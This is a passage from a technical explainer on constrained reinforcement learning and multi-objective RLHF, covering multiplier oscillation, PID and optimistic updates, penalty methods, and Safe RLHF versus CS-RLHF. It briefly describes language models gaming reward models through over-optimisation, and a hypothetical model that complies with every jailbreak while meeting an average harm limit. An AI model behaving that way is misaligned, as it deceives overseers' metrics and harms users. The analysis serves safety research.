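Training adjusts the numbers z, while a₀ represents the task reward, which receives the remaining weight λ₀ = 1 − Σ λ_k. Each limit's weight relative to the task reward is now λ_k/λ₀, or exp(z_k − a₀). This ratio can still grow as large as necessary, but the weights always sum to 1. For a single limit, the formula has the same effect as Bohez and colleagues' division by 1 + λ. With normalised multipliers, training stayed stable throughout the impossible phase.

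Normalisation protects the network, but the task reward still gets almost no weight as long as the impossible limit stays in place. Roy and colleagues mention earlier work that instead slows the multipliers down, so that a limit the agent still can't meet after a certain time stops being a strict requirement. The agent can then pursue the task, but it breaks a rule that the designer may have meant seriously.

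### Why the multipliers circle

Training can also fail when the limits are perfectly feasible. In the earlier example of an action to take 30% of the time, let p be the probability of that action. The Lagrangian, with higher values better for the agent, is

p (1 − λ) + 0.3 λ = (p − 0.3)(1 − λ) + 0.3

This is a bilinear game, since it is a straight line in p for any fixed λ and a straight line in λ for any fixed p. The solution is p = 0.3 and λ = 1. Let x = p − 0.3 and v = λ − 1 measure the distance from it. If both players take gradient steps of size α at the same moment, then

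x ← x − α v

v ← v + α x

When the agent takes the action too often, λ rises. Once λ exceeds 1, p starts to fall, but λ keeps rising until p is back at 0.3. By then the penalty is at its highest, so p falls well below 0.3. Eventually λ drops below 1 and the cycle starts again.

Squaring the two updates and adding them shows that x² + v² grows by a factor of 1 + α² each time, so the policy and multiplier spiral away from the solution. With α = 0.1, they circle it once every 63 updates or so, and after 100 updates they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. If the multiplier's update instead uses the policy's new position, they follow a closed loop around the solution but still never reach it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the outward spiral for bilinear games with any number of variables.

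The average over training behaves much better. Each update raises the multiplier by at least β times the excess, where β is the multiplier's step size, so over T updates

average excess ≤ ( λ_T − λ₀ ) / ( β T )

Here λ₀ and λ_T are the multiplier's first and last values. If λ climbs from 0 to 2 in 10,000 updates with β = 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.02. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero with more updates, even if no individual policy is good. But Li and colleagues point out that a company deploys the last policy, not the average one.

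M-PAC's main costs should oscillate less than the cost in the example, because they are KL divergences, which are curved. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reviews a 1988 analysis in which the curvature of the objective and of the constraint damps oscillation. The example's cost is a straight line in p, so it adds no damping, while a KL divergence adds some whenever its multiplier is above zero. The argument is less certain for a neural network, where the curvature with respect to the parameters can be positive or negative.

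### Multipliers that respond to the present

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like the one that keeps a room at a set temperature. The ordinary update is integral control, because it responds to the sum of all past violations. This explains why the multiplier lags behind the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost:

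λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the Δ, I and ∂ terms, respectively. Invented costs illustrate the effect, with a limit of 25, K_P = K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.

| Cost | Multiplier, integral term only | Multiplier with proportional term |
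|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The proportional term makes the multiplier rise and fall sooner. For very small steps, the 30% game without this term follows x″ = −x, the equation of a frictionless spring. The proportional term changes the equation to x″ = −x − K x′, where K is the strength of that term relative to the integral one. This adds friction, which brings the spring to rest. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still below its limit but rising quickly.

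They tested this on *Safety Gym*, where robots move towards goals among hazards. With ordinary multipliers, costs oscillated or overshot in most environments. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at cost limits from 50 to 200 while returns stayed good. The derivative term also removed the initial overshoot. Increasing the ordinary multiplier's step size stopped the oscillation too, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent's returns fell. In all four environments where they varied the step size, adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training across a wide range of step sizes.

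Larger rewards call for a larger multiplier, which makes these constants harder to choose. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's gradient to match the length of the reward's gradient. Learning then looked nearly the same when rewards were a tenth or ten times their usual size. With this correction, the designer has to multiply λ by the scaling factor to recover the actual trade-off between reward and cost.

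Others have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both earned an average reward of 2.91. The average cost was lower with PID, at 13.7 against 16.7, but the cost that only the worst 1% of episodes exceeded was higher, at 83 against 64. On a task with a robot arm, none of the multiplier methods converged. PID control seems worth trying when a multiplier visibly oscillates, but it does not solve every problem in constrained training.

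Measurements that lag behind the policy can also cause oscillation. Roy and colleagues found that the multipliers overshot when they were updated often from a large store of past data, because much of it came from earlier policies. In their smaller environment, they therefore updated the policy every 200 steps but the multipliers only every 2,000, using only the data from those 2,000 steps.

### Optimistic updates

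Li and colleagues address the same problem by prediction. Both players first take a provisional step, then use the provisional policy and multiplier to compute the real one. In the bilinear game, this amounts to replacing each gradient g_t with

2 g_t − g_{t−1}

which assumes that the next change will resemble the last. If the excess was 0.10 in the previous round and is 0.06 now, the ordinary update uses 0.06 and the optimistic one uses 0.02. In the game above, with α = 0.1, the players then spiral inwards, and after 100 updates they are at about 0.6 times their original distance instead of 1.64 times.

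The formula is closely related to PID control. It equals g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}), and the part in brackets, summed over many updates, reduces to the latest gradient plus a constant. If we ignore the rule that multipliers can't go below zero, an optimistic multiplier is therefore an ordinary one with a proportional term of equal strength. Stooke and colleagues let the designer choose the two strengths separately, while Li and colleagues prove more about the result.

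Their theorem states that the distance from the latest policy and multipliers to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update, if the step sizes are suitable and the program can choose any policy. With a neural network, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update. The theorem also assumes Slater's condition, which requires a policy that satisfies every limit with some margin, so the optimistic method doesn't help when the limits contradict each other.

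Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with essentially the 30% problem plus a small KL penalty. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary training failed to converge, while optimistic training converged. But a linear approximation near the solution suggests that ordinary training would also converge if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty adds damping.

The same caution applies to their test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, which had to be helpful while meeting a limit on harm. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version, which in this test changed only the multiplier's update, met the safety limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. This shows that the optimistic version is less sensitive to poorly chosen step sizes, but not that it beats ordinary multipliers with a well-chosen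 one. The models that judged the answers were also the ones used in training.

### A plain penalty instead

Gaurav and colleagues prefer to do without the multiplier's feedback loop, citing its oscillations. They use the penalty method, which maximises

J(π) − w · max( 0, J_k(π) − l_k )

The weight w is fixed, as in an ordinary fixed-weight reward, but it applies only to the part of the cost above the limit. In the 30% example, this gives the same score as the worst-case weights described earlier. That score peaks at exactly 30% for any w above 1, the optimal Lagrange multiplier for the limit. The designer therefore needs only an overestimate of the multiplier.

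Greatly overestimating w also causes problems, because the direction of training reverses abruptly at the limit. With w = 100, the slope changes from +1 to −99 as p passes 0.3. With a step size of 0.001, a tiny violation, or a noisy measurement mistaken for one, would lower p by 0.099. With a multiplier that has settled at 1, the opposing slopes cancel and the policy stays where it is.

To train the agent itself, Gaurav and colleagues set w to zero. Their program first changes the policy until its cost is within the limit, then improves the reward, and repeats the two steps. To learn the cost function, they use the penalty with a moderate or high weight, and they report oscillation with multipliers in this part of training. Their results are evidence that a penalty works well for learning the cost function, but don't show whether it works better than multipliers for training a policy. Papadopoulos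 and Vouros compared fixed and learned weights in the marble game, and their agent obeyed the rules less well with a multiplier fixed at 1.05 than with a learned one. However, they tried only that one fixed value and applied it to the whole divergence rather than to the excess.

### Five limits and an agent that does nothing

Adding more limits can produce an agent that obeys all of them and does nothing useful. Roy and colleagues encountered this problem in Arena, a video-game environment where a character has to reach a green tile. They also used a much larger map, OpenWorld, with buildings, tunnels and 50 pads that launch the character into the air. The limits were frequencies of the kind described earlier.

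| Behaviour | Limit in Arena | Limit in OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from a marker | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | none |
| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% of episodes | at least 80% of episodes |

The agent could observe how often it had shown each behaviour so far in the episode, which let it track its remaining allowance. Separate networks estimated the future reward and each future cost, so changing the multipliers didn't make the estimates outdated.

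With any one of the five behaviour limits in Arena, the agent learned to reach the goal and obey the limit within 3 million steps. The lava limit slowed learning most, while the limit on jumping had little effect. With all five limits at once, the agent obeyed them but did not learn to reach the goal, even after 10 million steps. Ubisoft describes this behaviour as overly conservative.

Normalised multipliers contribute to this. Suppose the z of each violated limit exceeds a₀ by 3. The task reward then keeps 4.7% of the total weight when the agent violates one limit, and only 1% when it violates five. By the time the agent has learned to obey the limits, it has settled into a trivial routine, and any attempt to travel breaks a limit and brings the penalties back. The beginner's car stays parked for the same reason when the fine is too high, although here the penalties were learned during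 training.

The remedy is to make success a limit too, by requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The multiplier on success then rises while the agent stays idle, and can outweigh the other multipliers and push the agent through policies that break the rules. With this limit added, the agent reached its goal and met all five behaviour limits.

Success is a rare event for a beginner, so the signal from this limit is weak at first. The task reward is more informative because it also includes small amounts for progress towards the goal. Roy and colleagues therefore lend it the multiplier on success, which they call a bootstrap constraint. The weight on the task reward becomes

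max( λ₀, λ_success )

While the agent fails, λ_success is large and the reward for progress counts heavily. Once the agent meets every limit, λ₀ dominates and training returns to maximising the reward. This version learned the task much faster. It also worked with a different learning algorithm, and in OpenWorld it met four behaviour limits after up to 50 million steps.

The 343 unsuccessful fixed-weight runs mentioned in the introduction took about a billion steps in total, while a constrained run with five preferences took 10 million. This comparison somewhat favors the constrained method, because each fixed-weight agent trained for only 3 million steps and none had the benefit of a success requirement. Even so, the difference is about a hundredfold, so constrained training could run much longer and still take fewer steps.

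The designer must also choose a threshold for the bootstrap constraint. Roy and colleagues explain that a high threshold prioritizes success, while a low one only helps the agent get started before the other constraints dominate. If the threshold requires success in 99% of episodes and the agent can't achieve that without breaking a rule, the success constraint conflicts with the others, and its multiplier rises along with theirs.

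## How are constraints used to train language models on several preferences?

To train a language model on human preferences, engineers usually ask people to choose between pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make highly scored responses more likely. The reward model r normally assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

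σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Many systems now combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, so their designers also have to choose between fixed weights and limits. They usually also want the language model to stay close to its starting point.

### The KL penalty and its coefficient

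A reward model predicts human judgements best on text like the text it learned from, and a language model in training tends to drift away from such text. The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token:

α log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) )

Here π₀ is the starting model, which serves as a fixed reference policy. Summed over a response, the penalty is on average α times the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. The coefficient α can stay fixed, or the program can adjust it towards a target divergence l. A common rule, which dates from 2019, is

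e = (KL − l) / l, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

α ← α (1 + η e)

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that α then changes like a Lagrange multiplier with threshold l. With l = 0.5 and a step size η of 0.1, a divergence of 0.55 raises α by 1%, and a divergence of 0.6 or more raises it by 2%.

M-PAC adds to its multipliers, whereas this rule changes α by a percentage. At 2% per update, α doubles in 35 updates whether it starts at 0.01 or at 10, so large rewards delay it much less than they delay M-PAC. But α never reaches zero, so some penalty remains even when the model is well within the target. The designer also has to choose a positive starting value.

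### When a higher score stops meaning a better reply

The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that raising a reward model's score improves a language model's responses only up to a point, after which they get worse. For example, the model may become wordy or invent facts to sound like an expert. With several reward models, each score can stop being useful at a different level, so no single stopping time suits them all.

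Moskovitz and colleagues call the level at which a score stops being useful its proxy point. They looked for proxy points by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words and phrasing of the model's line match the line a person wrote. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise.

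Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers judged quality by averaging six automatic measures, three of overlap with the real line and three of the text's variety and length. They chose these measures because they reveal over-optimisation, and did not try to model human preferences. The resulting score is a crude measure of quality. In one sample conversation, a doctor is about to examine a patient with a sore throat and a headache. A reply that asked about the patient's condition and any fever scored 0.70, while one that asked for the patient's name and then said "Moth" twice scored 0.60.

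When the researchers trained models on one reward at a time without a KL penalty, quality rose as the reward increased, up to a value called the proxy point, and then fell. They also fitted a surface to the quality measured at each combination of METEOR and intent scores. The surface peaked at a different combination from the two proxy points found separately, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards.

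An invented example shows how correlation can have this effect. Suppose quality is highest when two scores both equal 1, and falls with the squared distance of each from 1. If training on the first score alone also raises the second score at half the rate, quality peaks when the first score is 1.2, because going past 1 still improves the second. If the second score instead falls at half the rate that the first rises, quality peaks when the first score is 0.4. A target measured separately can therefore be too high or too low for joint training. The GPT-2 experiment used a single pair of rewards and didn't vary their correlation, so it doesn't show how large this effect usually is.

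### Holding each score at its target

The thresholds for the constrained models came from the joint proxy point and were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using these thresholds.

| Variant | What training optimises | Requirement on each score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Squared distance from the targets, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least the target |
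| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exactly the target |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the scores | At most the target, with a KL limit |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO minimize the KL divergence from the starting model, subject to constraints on the rewards. The idea comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who compare divergence to a resource that the model uses up to gain reward. Without the constraints, the best policy would be the starting model itself.

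The program combines a separate advantage for each goal:

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂) A_KL + w₁ A_METEOR + w₂ A_intent

The weights w come from the multipliers. In μ-PPO they lie between 0 and 1, so training can stop rewarding a high score but never penalises one. In ξ-PPO they lie between −1 and 1. If the METEOR score is above its target, w₁ can fall to, for example, −0.3, and training then makes responses with high METEOR scores less likely. Negative weights matter for over-optimisation because a score can pass its proxy point while the model is learning something else. In the experiments, μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past its target.

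The baseline was PPO with fixed weights on the two rewards and a KL coefficient that adjusted towards a target of 0.5. Each method ran for 128,000 training steps with five random seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which both minimise divergence, achieved higher quality than the other methods, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. All-PPO did worse, probably because its objective rewards the model for raising scores that the constraints hold down, which made its multipliers oscillate more.

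The results also depended on the thresholds. With targets 10% lower, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. With targets 10% higher, it optimized only the rewards and not the divergence, and ended up worse. The joint proxy point also gave better results than the two separate ones.

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by choosing PPO's weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. But four of those ten settings gave the two rewards equal weight. Multiplying both weights by the same number has no effect once the KL coefficient has settled at a value that holds the divergence at 0.5, because the coefficient grows in proportion. The search therefore covered only seven distinct trade-offs, apparently all with the same KL target. The constrained models could settle at whatever divergence their targets required,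 so PPO might have done better if the search had also varied the KL target.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a smaller gap. The policy that reaches given average scores with the least divergence has the exponential form of the earlier two-action example:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( μ₁ r₁(y) + μ₂ r₂(y) )

Here y is a whole response, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the final multipliers relative to the weight on divergence. This policy is also the best one for a fixed-weight reward with a KL penalty. In the two-action example, minimising divergence while requiring an average reward of 0.395 gives the same policy as maximising the average reward while limiting divergence to 0.1. So ξ-PPO's advantage must come from finding better weights or from changing them during training. Moskovitz and colleagues favour the second explanation and cite earlier work in which fixing the weights at their optimal values did not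 lead to the solution.

They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds. ξ-PPO held its quality better, which fits the idea that fixed weights suit only the training length they were tuned for. But one ξ-PPO run became unstable after about twice the normal length, when its METEOR score fell below the target and its quality dropped.

### Finding the targets in one run

To avoid the ten trial runs, Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the thresholds during training with the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a maximum without gradients. With two rewards, it keeps three pairs of thresholds and repeatedly replaces the worst pair by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. If the better pairs are (0.46, 0.20) and (0.48, 0.22) and the worst is (0.42, 0.20), the next pair to try is (0.52, 0.22). ξ-PPO trains the model toward the new thresholds, and the program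 then measures the model's quality. Each pair gets at most an eighth of the run, so thresholds the model can't reach don't take up all the training.

This search took 256,000 steps, whereas ten trial runs and a final run of PPO take about 1.4 million. Its final quality compared well with that of the methods that took more steps. However, few combinations of the two scores were reachable, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good pair. In one example it settled on a local maximum instead of the best point.

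The search also beat PPO when BLEU was added as a third reward, and it used one-third as many steps. BLEU is another measure of word overlap and one of the six measures in the paper's quality score. Raising this reward can therefore raise the quality score directly, so the three-reward test is weaker evidence about over-optimisation. Every version of the method also needs some access to the true measure of quality during training. If that measure is human ratings, each new pair of thresholds requires another round of rating.

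### The same method with a learned reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested ξ-PPO as one of their baselines, with a more typical reward and a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca-7B. An 8-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, were trained on its choices and supplied the reward for training.

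They changed ξ-PPO to use one learned reward instead of two rule-based ones. They also kept its multiplier between −1 and 1 with a simple cap, because the original smooth function responded too slowly in a run with few updates. To set the target, they trained several models with ordinary PPO, noted where the gold score began to fall in each run, and took the most cautious value.

The constraint held the training reward near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Response lengths also varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues describe this baseline as the least stable of the methods whose lengths they compared, and they conclude that a threshold on the training reward may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. Many policies earn the same average score from a reward model, some with good responses and others with responses that exploit the model's mistakes.

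This result doesn't rule out the constrained design. Only one policy reaches a given average reward with the least divergence, so if training had settled on that policy, the gold score would have settled too. The gold score kept changing, which suggests that the policy did too, perhaps because the multiplier was oscillating. The constrained method was also a baseline in this test, so it may have been tuned less than the competing method. Still, the test shows that a training reward close to its target is weak evidence that training has converged or that the responses are good.

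The BSPO method restricts which tokens the language model uses. A second output of the reward model predicts the next token in the text that the reward model was trained on. If this output gives a token a probability below 0.0001, training assigns a very low value to text that includes the token. The value estimates for other text are meant to stay the same, provided the language model avoids the penalised tokens.

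Dai and colleagues tested whether such tokens signal unreliable scores by comparing responses from three ordinary PPO runs with the starting model's responses. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the PPO response contained no such tokens, and on 58% to 62% when it contained them. BSPO achieved the highest gold scores with all three sizes of reward model. The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, whose judgements are less consistent.

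### Keeping, adapting or dropping the KL term

Dai and colleagues tried several KL penalty coefficients and found that over-optimisation began at divergences where BSPO was still improving. The region near the starting model differs from the region where the reward model is reliable, so a tight KL limit can rule out good responses that the reward model would score correctly, while a loose one admits responses that it would score wrongly. BSPO can still be combined with a KL penalty, which its pseudocode includes as an option.

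Methods that rely on learned reward models generally keep the term but use it in different ways. Moskovitz and colleagues adapt its coefficient in their PPO baseline and make the term itself the objective in their best variants, while Latham and Moharrami fix its weight.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is stronger when a program can check the answers. Comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one stays accurate however far the model moves from its starting point. DAPO, the algorithm for reasoning models described earlier, omits the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Omitting the penalty removes the need for a coefficient, but also removes any protection for abilities that the check doesn't measure, such as writing readable explanations.

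A designer can protect such abilities with further rewards or limits, but GRPO can change how much each one counts, because it usually subtracts the group's average from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, 8 are correct and 1 breaks a length limit. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for violations. If the program normalises the two scores separately and adds them with a multiplier of 1, a violation counts about twice as much as a wrong answer. If 8 answers broke the limit, the two would count equally with the same multiplier.

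If the program normalises the reward and violation scores separately within each group, the penalty on each violation depends on how rare violations are in that group, and the multiplier no longer measures how much reward would be gained by loosening the limit. The program can avoid this by using the multiplier to combine the scores before normalising the total, which keeps the ratio between their weights the same in every group.

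### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, applies a constraint to the conflict between helpfulness and safety. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and one that always complies will sometimes help people do damage. Safe RLHF trains a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and solves

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d

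Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and d is the harm threshold. PPO updates the policy while a learned multiplier adjusts the weight on harm, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

In Safe RLHF, people compare the same responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also label responses as harmful or harmless (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The threshold and the multiplier determine the trade-off during training, so nobody has to decide how much extra help would justify a little more harm.

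Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticise both the cost model and the learned multiplier. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons as well as harm labels, and the comparisons outnumber the labels as responses are added. Five responses to a prompt have 5 labels but 10 possible comparisons, and twenty have 20 labels but 190. Even when all the responses are harmless, the comparisons push up the cost of those that are slightly less safe, possibly far enough for the model to classify them as harmful.

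They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. One response told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick isn't realistic and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this harmless answer 0.80 and classified it as unsafe. Their own classifier, trained directly on harm labels, scored it 0.05. The classifier matches human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Its training labels don't account for the user's intent, so any information that could help someone cause harm counts as unsafe.

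### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with the penalty Gaurav and colleagues use, which penalizes any excess over the limit. Their method, CS-RLHF, applies this penalty to the average harm cost with a fixed weight λ and adds the usual KL penalty. They argue that learned multipliers make training unstable and that the usual guarantees cover only the average of many policies, which is impractical to compute for a large model. The optimistic updates described earlier address the same weakness while keeping the multiplier.

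Their theorem states that if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. With R_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε, because the best and worst rewards can then differ by 2R_max. In practice they use a moderate λ and report that this is enough to keep the model safe.

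Liu and colleagues use a bound that helps explain why a moderate λ can be enough. If some policy meets the limit with a margin ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the reward lost by using that policy, divided by ξ. Suppose a cautious model has an average reward of 7 out of a possible 10 and stays 0.2 below the harm limit. The lost reward is at most 3, so the optimal multiplier is at most 3/0.2 = 15, and a λ slightly above 15 would be enough. The designer needs a cautious model to make this estimate, but one that refuses most requests might work.

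The theorem describes the best possible policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In human comparisons, CS-RLHF won about 60% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It changed both the cost model and the penalty, so that figure doesn't show whether the fixed penalty was better than a learned multiplier. The cost model could account for much of the gain, because neither method can enforce a sensible limit if the cost model misclassifies locksmiths as criminals.

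### A threshold needs a zero point

A program cannot determine from comparisons alone whether a response meets a threshold. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predicted choices, but it could make an impossible requirement, such as an average score of at least 3, trivial to meet. Latham and Moharrami therefore require the designer to state the threshold on the same calibrated scale as the reward. As an alternative, they mention requiring a given improvement over the starting model, which avoids the problem because adding the same constant to both models' scores doesn't change the difference between them.

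Another solution is to use harm labels, which mark the boundary between harmless and harmful. Liu and colleagues use such labels in a method that has no fitted reward or cost model. In each round, people compare two interactions for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and also say whether a single interaction is harmless enough. If half of them say yes, the method treats that interaction as exactly on the limit. Otherwise, it uses the share who said yes to estimate how far the interaction is from the limit, and adjusts the multiplier accordingly.

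The comparisons work in a similar way. If 73% of people prefer one interaction to another, then under the logistic formula its reward is higher by 1. Estimating the difference directly from people's answers avoids the errors a reward model makes when judging unfamiliar text, but it requires many answers about the same pair. With 100 raters, sampling error alone would typically put the estimate between about 0.8 and 1.2. Training also needs new comparisons as the policy changes.

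Liu and colleagues prove that their two algorithms approach the best constrained policy at a known rate. One estimates advantages from the comparisons, and the other makes small random changes to the policy and uses people's judgments of which version behaves better. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the policy can set the probability of every action in every state separately, and that the formula linking rewards to choices is known. A neural language model can't set each probability separately, so the result supports the general approach more than any particular training run.

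The opposite approach is to collect all the comparisons in advance. Latham and Moharrami analyse this case when a policy must serve one group of people while guaranteeing another a minimum average reward. With a limited number of comparisons, the estimated reward of the protected group may be too high, so a policy that appears to meet the requirement may actually fall short. They therefore calculate an error margin for each policy and subtract it from the estimate. If the required average is 0.55, the estimate is 0.62 and the margin is 0.05, the true average is at least 0.57 with high probability, so the policy can be accepted.

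The margin is wider for policies that favour kinds of responses rare in the data. It relies on the true reward being a weighted sum of known features of the text, and training a larger reward model on the same comparisons doesn't establish that.

### An average limit and a single answer

All these methods limit an average, so they do not bound the harm of any single answer. In Safe RLHF, harmful responses should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. If nine safe answers to harmless questions each have a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer has a cost of 9, the average is 0 and the model meets a threshold of zero.

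Costs that cannot be negative prevent this kind of offsetting. CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1, so if their average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can have a cost of 0.5 or higher. A designer can do something similar with other cost models by replacing negative costs with zero before averaging. The ten answers above would then have an average cost of 0.9. But a limit on how often harmful answers occur does not control which users receive them.

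Suppose 1% of the training prompts are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent, such as a scene in a story. A model that complies with every jailbreak but answers every other prompt harmlessly meets a 1% limit on harmful answers during training. But an attacker who sends only jailbreaks gets a harmful answer every time. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not cover individual prompts or responses, or a change in the mix of prompts.

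Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for lacking guarantees about individual answers, which they consider essential against jailbreaks. But their own penalty also applies to the average cost. They explain that a limit on every answer would make training depend on the worst response the model could give, and they expect such training to be brittle. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some small probability, so training alone may not be able to satisfy a strict limit on every answer.

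A designer who needs a rule for each answer can instead run a classifier on the finished text and block any answer that scores above a threshold. This limits the score of every answer users see, but how well it limits harm depends on the classifier. A classifier that agrees with people 92% of the time will still let some harmful answers through and block some harmless ones.
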